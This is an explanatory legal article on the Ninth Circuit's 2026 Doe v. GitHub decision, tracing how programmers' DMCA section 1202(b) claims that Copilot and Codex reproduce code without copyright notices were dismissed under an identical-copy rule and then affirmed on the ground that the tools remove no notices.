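# Doe v. GitHub: the Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on AI-generated code and copyright notices

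## What did the Ninth Circuit decide about GitHub Copilot?

In *Doe v. GitHub*, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, two AI tools that write code. The programmers say that these tools sometimes reproduce their code without their names, copyright notices and license terms, and that US law forbids this. On September 16, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim as the programmers had argued it.

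Judge Eric Miller wrote the opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (No. 24-7700, 2026). The other panel members were Judge Sidney Thomas and Stanley Blumenfeld Jr., a visiting trial judge from the Central District of California. The panel affirmed the dismissal of the claim by Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California. The dispute concerns section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which forbids removing or altering copyright management information (CMI). CMI is information that accompanies a work and identifies it, its author, its owner or its terms of use.

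The panel reached three results:

- The programmers had standing, the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show a real or sufficiently likely injury. They had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of one.
- Their output theory failed. This is the claim that a model violates section 1202(b) when it emits code resembling a protected work without that work's CMI. Miller held that Copilot and Codex, on the programmers' own description, do not take CMI off an existing copy but create new works that never had any.
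- The programmers had forfeited their input theory, the claim that the companies stripped CMI from code while preparing or using it for training. Because they had not raised it properly, the panel did not consider whether it was sound.

The Ninth Circuit said a plaintiff must allege that the defendants "removed or altered CMI [copyright management information] from copies of existing protected works", as quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had filed a brief for the companies. Alleging that a similar or derivative work lacks the CMI is not enough without facts showing that someone removed or altered it.

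CCIA's full headline overstates the ruling by crediting the Ninth Circuit with saving AI training. The panel did not decide the programmers' theory about training, and Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* highlighted their failure to give proper notice of that theory in its one-sentence summary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had also filed a brief against the programmers' reading of the statute. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, published by the group on the day of the decision, Mullin (2026) called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers. The losing side were also programmers, and the Authors Guild and several publishers' associations had supported them.

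### GitHub, open-source licenses and Copilot

Source code is text that programmers write in a programming language, which other software turns into instructions a machine can run. Programmers usually put their names and notices in comments, which are lines the machine ignores, or in a separate license file. The program runs equally well without the names and notices.

GitHub is a platform where developers store, manage and share code in repositories, one for each project. GitHub says it has over 150 million developers and 518 million projects. According to Miller, no other service hosts more open-source software, which is software whose authors have published its source code.

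Public code usually comes with a license that lets other people use and modify it on certain conditions. One of the most common conditions is attribution. In an earlier order in this case, which FindLaw reproduces, the trial court explained that a user who creates a GitHub repository can pick one of thirteen suggested licenses from a dropdown menu. Two of them waive copyright, and the other eleven require every copy or derivative work to include attribution to the owner, a copyright notice and the license terms. Each plaintiff had published code under one of those eleven.

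Codex is OpenAI's tool for drafting code from a programmer's instructions. Copilot is a paid subscription service that GitHub and OpenAI built together using a modified version of Codex. Miller treated the two as working the same way in all respects relevant to the case and called both "Copilot."

Both are built on a large language model. During training, software runs the model on existing code and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it assigns a high probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. When a programmer later types, for example, the first line of a function that sorts a list, the model computes which short piece of text is likely to follow, adds it, and repeats until it has produced a whole block of code. The programmers described this similarly in their complaint, writing that Copilot produces the "most statistically likely completion" based on its training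 examples. They alleged that those examples ran to billions of lines and included every available public repository on GitHub.

Sometimes the most likely continuation is a passage from the training data. The programmers alleged that Copilot at times produces identical copies of code it was trained on, and that this becomes more likely as the model gets bigger. They gave examples of it reproducing their own code "essentially verbatim". They said that when Copilot does this, it leaves out the attribution, the copyright notice and the license terms.

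### What section 1202(b) forbids

The provision is in Title 17 of the United States Code, which contains copyright law. The summary that court staff attached to the opinion mistakenly cites "18 U.S.C. § 1202(b)". Title 18 is the federal criminal code, and Miller's own text cites Title 17.

In *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, Judge Marsha Berzon (2018) summarized Section 1202(c)'s definition of CMI as covering the title, the author, the copyright owner, the terms and conditions for use, and other identifying information in a copyright notice or conveyed in connection with the work. Because the definition includes terms of use, someone who keeps the author's name on open-source code but deletes the license text has still removed CMI. The information doesn't have to be visible to a casual viewer, since Berzon accepted that the hidden data inside a digital photograph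 can contain CMI.

Section 1202(b) then prohibits three acts:

1. intentionally removing or altering CMI;
2. distributing CMI, or importing it for distribution, knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority;
3. distributing works or copies of works, importing them for distribution, or publicly performing them, knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without authority.

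The second act, under (b)(2), involves distributing the CMI itself, such as a doctored copyright line, while the third, under (b)(3), involves distributing the work.

None of these three acts is unlawful if the copyright owner or the law has authorized it. The plaintiff must also prove two things about the defendant's state of mind. First, the defendant must have removed the CMI intentionally, under (b)(1), or known that it had been removed, under (b)(2) and (b)(3). Second, the defendant must have known, or in a civil suit had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

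Suppose a programmer copies a file from a public repository, deletes the comment that names its author, and sells the result as original work. The deletion falls under (b)(1) and the sale under (b)(3), and one can easily argue that the seller knows the missing name will hide the copying. A customer who passes the file on without knowing it ever carried a name does not meet the first test, and so violates neither provision. Cases are harder when a company knows that notices disappear but has no particular infringement in mind, as in *Stevens v. CoreLogic*.

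### How courts test the second kind of knowledge

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for real estate agents. They kept the copyright and licensed the pictures to the agents, who uploaded them to listing databases that ran on CoreLogic's software. To save space, the software made a smaller copy of each picture and deleted the original. The standard pre-written components it used for resizing could not read or write the data embedded in image files, so the copies kept visible watermarks but lost the embedded data. Stevens and Vandel sued in 2014, alleging that CoreLogic had removed copyright management information (CMI) and then distributed pictures without it.

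The photographers lost because they had not shown the second kind of knowledge. They mainly argued that embedded data is one way to identify a stolen photograph, so removing it might let someone use a picture undetected. Berzon wrote that this "generic approach won't wash", because the same is true whenever anyone removes CMI. If a general possibility were enough, the statute's words about inducing or concealing infringement would add nothing.

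The court instead required a plaintiff to show affirmatively that the defendant was aware of the probable future impact of its actions. A plaintiff can do this by demonstrating, for example, a past "pattern of conduct" or a "modus operandi". The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that infringement has already happened or is certain to follow, but the evidence must support an inference that it is likely to result from the removal.

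The photographers' own testimony defeated their claim on this point. Before the lawsuit, Vandel had never looked at the embedded data of any photograph in a listing database. He had learned of an unauthorized use twice, both times from the agent who had commissioned the pictures. Stevens had not known that right-clicking on an online picture could show its data. The photographers could not name any infringement that the missing data had helped, and Berzon added that a person who wants to use a photograph undetected can remove the data without CoreLogic's help.

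Berzon drew support from the history of the provision, which Congress enacted to carry out two 1996 international copyright treaties. The first draft of the relevant treaty article would have banned knowingly removing such information without authority, without requiring any link to infringement. Delegates asked for a connection to an infringing purpose, and the drafters added the language about inducing, enabling, facilitating or concealing infringement. When Congress was considering the US bill, the Register of Copyrights, Marybeth Peters, testified that its provisions "do not apply to those who act innocently".

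The test is arguably too strict for civil suits. Berzon took the phrases about patterns of conduct from a criminal case, *United States v. Todd*, where the statute required actual knowledge. In civil suits, Section 1202(b) also covers a defendant who only had reasonable grounds to know. A copyright owner who can show that a company should have foreseen infringement may have trouble showing anything as definite as a modus operandi.

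By contrast, Bersh (2026) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts have applied the intent requirement so weakly that it fails to limit the statute. Bersh thinks the problem is worst with language models, where the act of violating section 1202 may by itself be enough to establish intent. *Stevens* is compatible with this view even though the intent requirement decided the whole case, because the photographers lost at summary judgment, when the judge asks whether the parties have gathered enough evidence to justify a trial. Early in a lawsuit, a plaintiff only has to allege knowledge plausibly, which may not be difficult against a company that trained a model on licensed code and knew that its output came without notices. Bersh's concern also helps explain why so much of the argument over Copilot has been about other parts of the statute. Miller's stated ground for affirming was that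 Copilot removes nothing, which concerns the act rather than anyone's state of mind.

### What the court took as given

*Doe v. GitHub* reached the Ninth Circuit at that early stage. A defendant who files a motion to dismiss argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge therefore accepts the alleged facts, reads them in the light most favorable to the plaintiff, and asks whether they describe a violation. The judge does not have to accept legal conclusions, so a programmer cannot defeat the motion just by writing that a company "removed CMI". The complaint has to contain facts that would amount to removal.

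No court has made a finding in this case about how Copilot works. Miller attributed the account of statistical patterns and likely completions to the complaint. The programmers lost based on their own description of the tool, before either side had to prove anything about it. Another plaintiff could allege different facts about the same product, and CCIA, which welcomed the result, concedes that the decision is not a blanket defense for AI-generated code. CCIA says the court recognized that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI.

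The appeal also covered only part of the lawsuit. After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, the programmers had three claims left, the one under the DMCA and two for breach of contract. A party who loses one claim usually has to wait until the trial court finishes with the rest before appealing. Federal law allows an earlier appeal, called an interlocutory appeal, under section 1292(b) of Title 28. The trial judge can certify an order for appeal if it depends on an important and disputed question of law and an early answer might end the case sooner. The appeals court can then choose whether to hear it.

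Tigar's court certified its dismissal of the section 1202(b) claims for appeal on September 27, 2024, as Sinatra (2024) reported in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* gives the question on appeal as whether sections 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3) impose an "identicality" requirement, meaning that the work without CMI must be identical to the original. The judges heard argument in San Francisco on February 11, 2026, and decided seven months later. The appeal did not include the two contract claims.

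## Why did the programmers sue over missing notices instead of copying?

Two programmers filed the first complaint in federal court in San Francisco on November 3, 2022, under the names J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2. Doe 1 lived in California and Doe 2 in Illinois. Their suit was a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position if a judge approves. Their lawyers were the Joseph Saveri Law Firm and Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who also programs. Announcing the suit that day, Butterick (2022) wrote that the class might include millions of GitHub users. The lawyers knew of no earlier US class action that challenged the training and output of AI systems. A week later they filed a second suit for two more programmers, and the two cases became one. A fifth programmer joined in June 2023.

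The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2022) described how closely the defendants were connected. Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in October 2018. In July 2019 it invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm, and in 2020 it became the exclusive licensee of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GitHub and OpenAI released Copilot as a limited preview in June 2021 and opened it to individual subscribers a year later, at $10 a month or $100 a year. Copilot ran on Microsoft's cloud. These ties helped the programmers argue that all the companies were responsible for the same conduct. GitHub's support staff had told a customer that OpenAI did the training, so GitHub might have used that as a defense if it had been sued alone.

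The programmers' allegations concern the Codex model that OpenAI released in August 2021, which took an instruction or the opening lines of a program and produced a continuation. OpenAI has since reused the name for a coding agent, which can carry out a programming task over many steps, and GitHub has listed that agent next to Anthropic's Claude. Miller described Codex as working "autonomously", which fits the agent better than the 2021 model.

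The claim about missing notices was one of eleven in the complaint, by the count in Corbet (2022), *Class action against GitHub Copilot*. The others included fraud, unfair competition, careless handling of personal data and two kinds of breach of contract. None was for copyright infringement, as OpenAI's lawyers pointed out in their January 2023 motion to dismiss, which HackerNoon republished.

### The examples of repeated code

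The first example, in HackerNoon's *OpenAI's Codex Works by Obfuscating the Rights of the Code it Was Trained On* (2023), started from a one-line prompt, the opening of a JavaScript function named "isEven" that should test whether a number is even. Codex completed it with code that keeps subtracting 2 from the number until it reaches 0 or 1. Codex then added lines that test the function on 50, 75 and -1, and gave the expected result for -1 as "??".

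Those question marks are the best evidence in the original complaint. They come from an exercise in Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, where they mark a blank for the reader to fill in. A programmer writing tests from scratch would have had no reason to type them. The function matches the book's solution except for its line breaks, which don't affect how it runs.

Copilot answered the same prompt with a single line that checks whether dividing by 2 leaves a remainder. The programmers traced it to another teaching text, Valeri Karpov's *Mastering JS*. The match is much weaker evidence of copying, because the line is a standard way to do this check. The programmers' own lawyers wrote that it was close to what a human programmer might use.

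The "isPrime" example, in HackerNoon's *Allegations of Copyright Infringement by GitHub Copilot* (2023), falls somewhere in between. Given the first line, Copilot produced a function that tests whether a number is prime by trying every smaller number from 2 up as a divisor. The lawyers called this "nearly a verbatim copy" of a function in *Think JavaScript*, by Matthew Curinga and others, but all eleven lines are identical in the two versions they printed.

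Even so, the match proves less than it seems to. The function is slower than it should be because it tries divisors beyond the square root of the number, which the lawyers described as a common beginner's error. If they are right, many beginners have probably written much the same function without opening Curinga's book. The lawyers also wrote that Copilot returns "what it has seen the most", which makes it harder to attribute this output to one author.

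The programmers' side wrote these prompts. Their lawyers introduced one test with the words "When we give Copilot the same prompt" and warned in a footnote that later versions of the tools might respond differently.

OpenAI's lawyers objected that the examples came from other people's textbooks. According to HackerNoon's reprint, the complaint also mentioned more distinctive code, including a well-known passage from the video game Quake III and code by Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University. But none of the plaintiffs had written that code either.

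The programmers filled this gap in June 2023 with an amended complaint that used their own repositories. In the example reprinted in HackerNoon's *DOE vs. Github* (2023), someone gave Copilot the first few lines of a file by Doe 2, and Copilot continued with what the lawyers called an essentially verbatim copy. The lawyers called the differences cosmetic and said that Doe 2's arrangement of the code appeared in only one place on GitHub. If that is right, the example avoids the main weakness of "isPrime", since Copilot could hardly have learned the passage from other people's code.

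Other matches were looser. *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI Training Data Cases* (2024), by the law firm Skadden, quotes the programmers as describing one kind of output as a "modified copy that recreates the same algorithm". Copyright doesn't protect algorithms, because they are methods. But a 2024 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts an allegation that Copilot, when prompted with one complete software test by Doe 5 and the name of the next, offered a verbatim copy of that second test.

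The public versions of the amended complaint black out the code to protect the programmers' identities, so outsiders cannot check how close the matches are. In the version HackerNoon reprinted, the lawyers wrote only that the outputs came "after prompting Copilot" and didn't name the person who entered the prompts. That person used the plaintiffs' own code as the prompt. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can reproduce a file, but few customers would happen to begin with Doe 2's opening lines, so the examples don't establish that any ordinary customer received the code.

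The programmers also had to allege that someone had removed the notices intentionally. They pointed out that early versions of Copilot sometimes produced license text. GitHub reported that in one case Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times during training. Later versions rarely produced license text, and the programmers alleged, in a passage that HackerNoon reprinted, that the companies had altered Copilot to stop it. GitHub said Copilot now needed a minimum amount of content in a file before it made suggestions. GitHub could have made that change innocently, to prevent useless suggestions.

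In 2022, GitHub introduced a filter that customers could switch on to block suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The programmers made the bolder allegation that GitHub had adjusted Copilot's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its output varies, so that copies with small cosmetic changes would get past the filter. They alleged this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they suspect something but cannot yet prove it. The allegation was also risky, because OpenAI was already arguing that section 1202(b) does not cover altered copies.

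### What an infringement claim would have required

Someone who copies open-source code without meeting its license conditions may lose the license's protection and infringe the copyright. Corbet noted that people normally treat breaking an open-source license as a copyright violation. So the programmers could have tried an infringement claim.

The lawyers' remarks about fair use suggest one reason the programmers didn't sue over copying. Fair use is the US defense that permits some copying of protected works without the owner's consent. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, had said in June 2021 that training on public data is fair use. The lawyers replied in the complaint that no court had considered the question, and that fair use is a defense only to infringement and "cannot be used to avoid liability here".

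Registration was another obstacle. Under section 411 of Title 17, the owner of a US work usually cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has acted on an application to register it. If the infringement began before registration, section 412 usually rules out statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that a plaintiff can claim without proving a loss. Many people who give their code away have never registered any of it. Without statutory damages, they would have to prove an actual loss, which is difficult when the code was free. Courts have generally not required registration for a section 1202 claim.

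An infringement claim also requires proof that the defendant copied original expression and that the result is substantially similar to it. This is hard to prove for software, because a short function often has only a few sensible forms. OpenAI's lawyers listed the doctrines that exclude such code from protection, including merger, which applies when an idea can hardly be expressed in any other way. Corbet doubted that a slow and buggy "isEven" function was creative enough for copyright. Bersh argues that section 1202, by contrast, can impose liability without proof that copyright protects the material.

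The programmers' lawyers were probably too confident that they had avoided the question of fair use. Section 1202(b) ties the removal of a notice to infringement, so OpenAI's lawyers argued that the programmers would have to show that the copying was not fair use. They called this a heavy burden after *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of some Oracle code was fair use.

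Fair use would still matter less than in an infringement case, because the infringement could be someone else's. Even if a court held that training Copilot was fair use, a customer might infringe by putting a long licensed function into a commercial product without its notices, and the programmers could argue that the companies should have foreseen this.

A section 1202 claim also looks better suited to a class action. Before approving a class that seeks damages, a judge asks whether the members' shared questions outweigh their individual ones. In an infringement case, the court might have to examine the ownership, registration, originality and similarity of every file. Under section 1202, the programmers could instead ask whether the companies had designed one product to leave out everyone's notices.

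The legal scholars Nguyen and Porter argue that class actions fit AI cases because the companies treated a whole group of people in functionally the same way. They focus on training, and their argument is less convincing for output, because a company may put every public repository through the same process, but Copilot doesn't repeat every repository. The proposed class covered anyone living in the United States who had a copyright in any work, offered that work under one of the eleven licenses, and stored it in a public GitHub repository after the start of 2015. This class was easy to define, but a person could belong to it without any sign that Copilot had ever repeated their code, so membership didn't show who had suffered a violation.

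### Where the $9 billion came from

Under section 1203 of Title 17, a plaintiff can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of section 1202. For infringement, section 504 allows $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, no matter how many copies were made.

Suppose Copilot gives the same passage from one registered program to 1,000 customers. Statutory damages for infringement would be between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if GitHub acted willfully. If each delivery violates section 1202, the damages would be between $2.5 million and $25 million.

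The programmers estimated that the companies owed more than $9 billion under section 1202. They started from the 1.2 million Copilot users that Microsoft had reported in June 2022. They assumed, in a passage that Techrights (2023) quotes, that each user had received just one unlawful output in all their time with Copilot. They then counted each output as three violations, for the missing attribution, the missing copyright notice and the missing license terms:

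1,200,000 users × 1 output × 3 violations × $2,500 = $9 billion

The first row below is the programmers' estimate, and each of the others changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Violations | At $2,500 each | At $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unlawful output per user, three violations per output | 3,600,000 | $9 billion | $90 billion |
| Two unlawful outputs per user | 7,200,000 | $18 billion | $180 billion |
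| One violation per output | 1,200,000 | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Only 1% of users receive an unlawful output | 36,000 | $90 million | $900 million |

The last row also comes from the complaint, where the lawyers called it an extreme underestimate. Its 1% is an assumption about users. GitHub had separately said that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions may contain a passage longer than about 150 characters that matches the training data. That figure doesn't measure how many users received licensed code.

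The programmers had no measurement to support their figure of one unlawful output per user. They also counted each output three times, which is open to dispute because a court could treat the loss of a whole license header as one removal. By their count, even the minimum damages come to $7,500 per user of a service that cost $10 a month.

Statutory damages for infringement would depend on how many registered works Copilot had copied. For 10,000 works, the range would be $7.5 million to $300 million, or as much as $1.5 billion if the infringement was willful. These amounts would be the same whether Copilot had 12,000 users or 1.2 million.

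### Attribution and the fair use question

The programmers saw attribution as what authors received in exchange for letting others use their code. They wrote in the complaint that licenses require it so that later programmers can credit earlier ones and follow the terms. Someone who finds a function in a repository can read the license there, but someone who gets the same function from Copilot may not know that it has an author or that any conditions apply. On this view, the programmers left out infringement because their grievance was the missing notices, not because they were avoiding the issue.

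The remedies the programmers requested only partly fit this account. According to Corbet, they first asked for an order making Copilot include the licensing and attribution information, as someone who wanted credit would. They then asked for attorney's fees and made nine requests for statutory and punitive damages. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces open-source licenses, responded that ethical enforcement should aim for compliance and avoid pursuing financial gain. The lawyers also accused GitHub of trying to replace much of open source with a paid product, which better attribution would not have fixed.

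Critics worried more about the claim's effect on other people. EFF (2025), the digital-rights group that supported the companies' reading of the statute, argued that the claim would create a freestanding right of attribution, so even someone making fair use of a work could be sued for leaving out the author's name. Bersh goes further and warns that section 1202 "swallows questions of infringement and fair use entirely".

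The programmers answered in the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025) that the knowledge requirement limits the statute to "truly bad actors". EFF accepted that such limits might let many people making fair use of a work win in the end, but thought the cost of litigation and the threat of large, unpredictable penalties would push many of them to settle first. Even a company that was 99% sure of defeating a $9 billion claim, the programmers' own figure, would face an expected loss of $90 million before paying its lawyers.

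## How did the trial court come to require an identical copy?

On May 11, 2023, Judge Tigar let the programmers go ahead with the main part of their claim about missing notices, although the companies had already argued that section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies. He accepted that argument eight months later, after the programmers had rewritten their complaint, and in June 2024 he dismissed the claim for good.

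### Three orders in thirteen months

The first complaint accused the companies of violating several parts of section 1202. Tigar dismissed the claims under section 1202(a), which forbids false CMI, and (b)(2), which covers distributing the CMI itself. The programmers could have amended both claims but did not bring them back. Their claims under (b)(1), for removing CMI, and (b)(3), for distributing works without it, survived. Tigar later summarized this ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, which he signed on January 3, 2024, though legal citations often give January 22.

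The programmers alleged that the companies knew the training code carried notices and had trained the model to stop reproducing them. Tigar thought this was enough to infer that the companies had designed their tools to remove CMI from any licensed code the tools reproduced. He also thought the companies plausibly had reason to know that removing it carried a substantial risk of infringement. According to Bersh, he called the difference between leaving a notice out and removing it a "semantic distinction" that was "not meaningful". The Ninth Circuit later relied on much the same distinction to rule against the programmers. Tigar did not decide in May 2023 whether the copy had to be identical.

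The programmers put examples of their own code into the June 2023 complaint because Tigar had ruled that they could not seek damages without such examples. The examples allowed Does 1, 2 and 5 to seek damages, but they also showed that most of the copies were inexact. The programmers wrote that Copilot's output was often verbatim but that "even more often it is a modification", and they described their own examples as variations or functional equivalents of the licensed code.

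The companies argued that the programmers' own allegations defeated their claim, and Tigar agreed. Because he had left the question open in May, he was free to decide it. In January 2024, he held that section 1202(b) requires an identical copy and dismissed the claims under (b)(1) and (b)(3). The programmers cited two earlier cases about software, but Tigar said the judges in those cases had decided only whether certain text counted as CMI. He doubted that new facts could save the claim, but he let the programmers amend it "out of abundance of caution".

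The same order recounts an allegation that doesn't fit this reasoning, that Copilot had completed a software test with a verbatim copy of Doe 5's code. Tigar did not explain why that fell short. He may have regarded the test as a fragment of a larger file, and so not as an identical copy of the work. GitHub and Microsoft's *Response to Petition for Permission to Appeal Order* (2024) makes a similar argument, that Copilot does not output copies of any complete "work". If this was Tigar's reason, his requirement is much harder to meet than it sounds, because a tool that suggests a few lines at a time will rarely reproduce a whole file.

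The programmers asked Tigar to reconsider in February 2024, and he declined. They had also filed a third version of the complaint, with two new arguments that Copilot produces identical copies. Tigar rejected both arguments on June 24, 2024, in an order attached to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Petition for Permission to Appeal Order Certified Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)*.

The programmers first argued that GitHub's filter for blocking suggestions that match public code proves that Copilot can produce such matches. Tigar answered that the filter's existence doesn't make a copy of the programmers' code any more likely, and that the matches might be short, common functions. His answer is fair about their own code but less convincing about Copilot in general, since GitHub had said that about 1% of suggestions may match training code. The programmers also relied on a study of memorization, but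 Tigar gave it little weight because it did not concern their works. He added that they had tried to make Copilot produce an identical copy of their code and had failed.

This time Tigar dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the programmers could not file it again in his court. The case continued on their claim that the companies had breached the open-source licenses.

### Where the requirement came from

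Tigar gave little reasoning of his own for requiring an identical copy and mostly quoted other trial judges in the Ninth Circuit. In June 2024 he wrote that their decisions "compel" his conclusion. He described the Texas decision that best supported the programmers as non-binding, but the California and Hawaii decisions he followed were not binding either, because one trial judge's decision never binds another.

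The most influential of them was *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal* (2020). Kirk Kara engraved its CMI on its jewelry and accused a jewelry seller of copying the designs. The judge compared pictures of the pieces side by side and found that the seller "did not make identical copies of Plaintiff's works and then remove the engraved CMI". This makes sense on those facts, because a jeweler who makes a new ring in a similar style has not removed an engraving from anything.

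In *Frost-Tsuji Architects v. Highway Inn* (2015), a Hawaii architecture firm sued over a drawing that lacked its CMI. The judge rejected the claim and noted that the drawing was "not identical" to the firm's own. As Bersh reads the decision, the judge might have inferred that someone had removed the CMI if the drawings had matched. On this reading, the difference was evidence about whether anyone had removed the CMI. If two drawings match line for line, someone probably copied the file and deleted the name, but if they differ, someone may have drawn the second from scratch. In *Kirk Kara*, the judge turned this evidence into a rule that there is no violation unless the works are identical.

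Later judges who adopted the rule relied on *Kirk Kara*, either directly or through each other's decisions. Critics point out that none of the three decisions cited in *Kirk Kara* requires identical copies. In one of them, *Fischer v. Forrest* (2018), the judge wrote that successful claims had involved works "substantially or entirely reproduced", a looser test. Bersh thinks the critics go too far, because in another, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (1999), the judge limited the statute to removal from the plaintiff's "product or original work". The Ninth Circuit affirmed *Frost-Tsuji* in 2017, but in an unpublished decision, which does not bind later courts.

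GitHub and Microsoft offered a better reason for the rule than Tigar did. Section 1202 defines CMI as information conveyed "in connection with copies" of a work. A variation on a work never had CMI attached to it, so nobody can remove CMI from it. The companies defended what they called a "substantial identicality" rule, which did not require literal identity. In their example, someone entered 22 lines of Doe 1's code and Copilot produced code that differed from Doe 1's next lines in length, structure and syntax. They argued that no judge would call this a copy under either version of the rule.

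The programmers' main textual argument was that the word "identical" does not appear in section 1202. Congress used it in the neighboring section 1201, where an exemption for libraries depends on whether an "identical copy" is available in another form. Their lawyers at the Joseph Saveri Law Firm argued that Congress would have repeated the word in section 1202 if it had wanted the same limit there. The companies replied that Congress had also left out words such as "adaptation" and "derivative", which would have widened the section. Neither omission proves much, because the dispute is about what "remove" and "copies" mean.

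### Why other trial judges disagreed

The Texas case that Tigar declined to follow was *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management* (2023). GitHub and Microsoft themselves described it as an unmistakable attempt to copy an entire work with only superficial changes. The Texas judge called those changes "a thin veil over the facially obvious copying" and saw no reason to add the word "identical" to the statute. Under an identical-copy requirement, a person could take someone's manual, delete the author's name, reword a few sentences and escape liability.

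In *Beijing Meishe v. TikTok* (July 2024), the plaintiff alleged that TikTok's source code was "strikingly similar" to portions of its own, with small typographical differences and obviously altered CMI. A judge in Tigar's own district refused to dismiss the claim so early in the case. She noted that other judges were divided over the identicality requirement and said that the facts before her differed too much from the cases TikTok cited. The programmers' lawyers overstated her ruling when they wrote that she had rejected the requirement.

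In these two cases the plaintiffs alleged that the defendant had taken an existing copy and edited it, while the defendants in *Kirk Kara* and *Frost-Tsuji* had apparently made something new. This difference explains much of the disagreement. It also makes Copilot hard to classify, because the companies trained the model on files that came with notices, but the model generates each suggestion piece by piece.

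The facts don't explain all of it, though. In *O'Neal v. Sideshow* (2022), a judge in the Central District of California dismissed a claim over visual art even though the defendant had changed only the art's opacity and position. The judge in *ADR* would probably have let that claim continue.

Two more decisions came out shortly before Tigar sent the question to the Ninth Circuit. In *Real World Media v. Daily Caller* (August 2024), a news site argued that exact copies of parts of a video can never violate section 1202(b). The judge, in Washington, D.C., rejected this argument and wrote that it would be odd if a defendant could escape liability by distributing "99% rather than 100%" of a work. But he called the dispute over identical copies a "red herring" in that case, so he did not fully reject the identical-copy requirement. An Arizona judge did reject it on September 24, 2024, in *New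 Parent World v. True to Life Productions*, holding that a copy need not be identical and that the decisions cited in *Kirk Kara* do not support the rule in that case.

The two sides counted these decisions differently. The programmers' lawyers, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, listed five trial court rulings against the requirement and three for it, not counting Tigar's. GitHub and Microsoft said that only *ADR* truly conflicted with Tigar's ruling and that the other disagreements were semantic. The programmers overstated their support, as *Beijing Meishe* shows. The companies' count was too low because neither side cited *New Parent World*, which a court in the Ninth Circuit decided three weeks before the companies filed their brief.

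The companies' stronger argument was that no judge had approved a claim over short, modified pieces of code like those in this case. Even a judge who agreed with *ADR* might have dismissed Doe 1's example.

### Why Tigar sent the question to the Ninth Circuit

The programmers asked Tigar in July 2024 to certify his ruling for an interlocutory appeal. They called the DMCA claim the "heart" of their class action and, according to GitHub and Microsoft, said it represented most of the damages they wanted.

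Tigar agreed on September 27, 2024. He found that the question was purely one of interpretation and that the DMCA claim could go forward if the programmers were right. He knew of no appeals court that had ruled on it, and he listed trial judges on both sides, including one in his own district who had followed his reasoning in August. Without an early answer, the parties might finish gathering evidence on the contract claim and then have to gather more for a revived DMCA claim.

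He also paused the rest of the case. It was still at an early stage, and the companies did not claim that a delay would harm them.

The Ninth Circuit could still refuse the appeal, and GitHub and Microsoft urged it to do so in October 2024, calling the request "an advisory opinion waiting to happen". They argued that the programmers had suffered no injury, a question the judges would have to consider first. They said that the programmers had never identified the copyrighted works at issue or alleged that anyone had infringed them, and that one of Doe 2's examples was just a list, which copyright would hardly protect. They also argued that the claim would fail anyway under *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, because the programmers had not explained how the missing notices were likely to lead to infringement. If so, a ruling on identical copies would not change the result.

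These were serious objections. Judges usually interpret a statute better when they can see what happened, and here they would have no findings about Copilot and no agreed example of a copied work. But several other AI cases raised the same question, and trial judges in the same district were answering it differently. Waiting for a final judgment could have prolonged the disagreement for years.

On December 19, 2024, the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the appeal. Under *Yamaha Motor Corp. v. Calhoun*, a 1996 Supreme Court decision, the judges could decide any issue that Tigar's order fairly included, not just the question Tigar had certified. Miller's panel could therefore ask the more basic question of whether Copilot removes anything at all.

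### A proposal for language models only

While the judges were considering the case, Bersh proposed a compromise in a student article published in March 2026. Courts would require an identical copy in section 1202 claims against language models, but not necessarily in every other kind of case. Bersh accepts that the usual argument for the requirement, based on the word "copies", has weak support in earlier decisions, and instead bases the requirement on the defendant's knowledge.

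The model for this is section 1202(e), which can excuse broadcasters who do not intend to help infringement. It applies when they cannot feasibly avoid a violation, or can do so only at undue financial cost. For example, a television station may cut off a film's credits to show a news bulletin. An early draft of the law had no such exemption, but a House committee wrote that broadcasters' ordinary practices would be lawful anyway, because broadcasters do not act with the knowledge the law requires. Bersh concludes that judges can excuse AI developers in the same way. Bersh argues that developers can filter out exact copies of training data but cannot reliably detect output that is merely similar, so they should be liable only for exact copies.

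Placing the rule in the knowledge requirement lets a judge give the word "copies" the same meaning for jewelers and AI companies, since people in different industries can know different things about the results of their actions.

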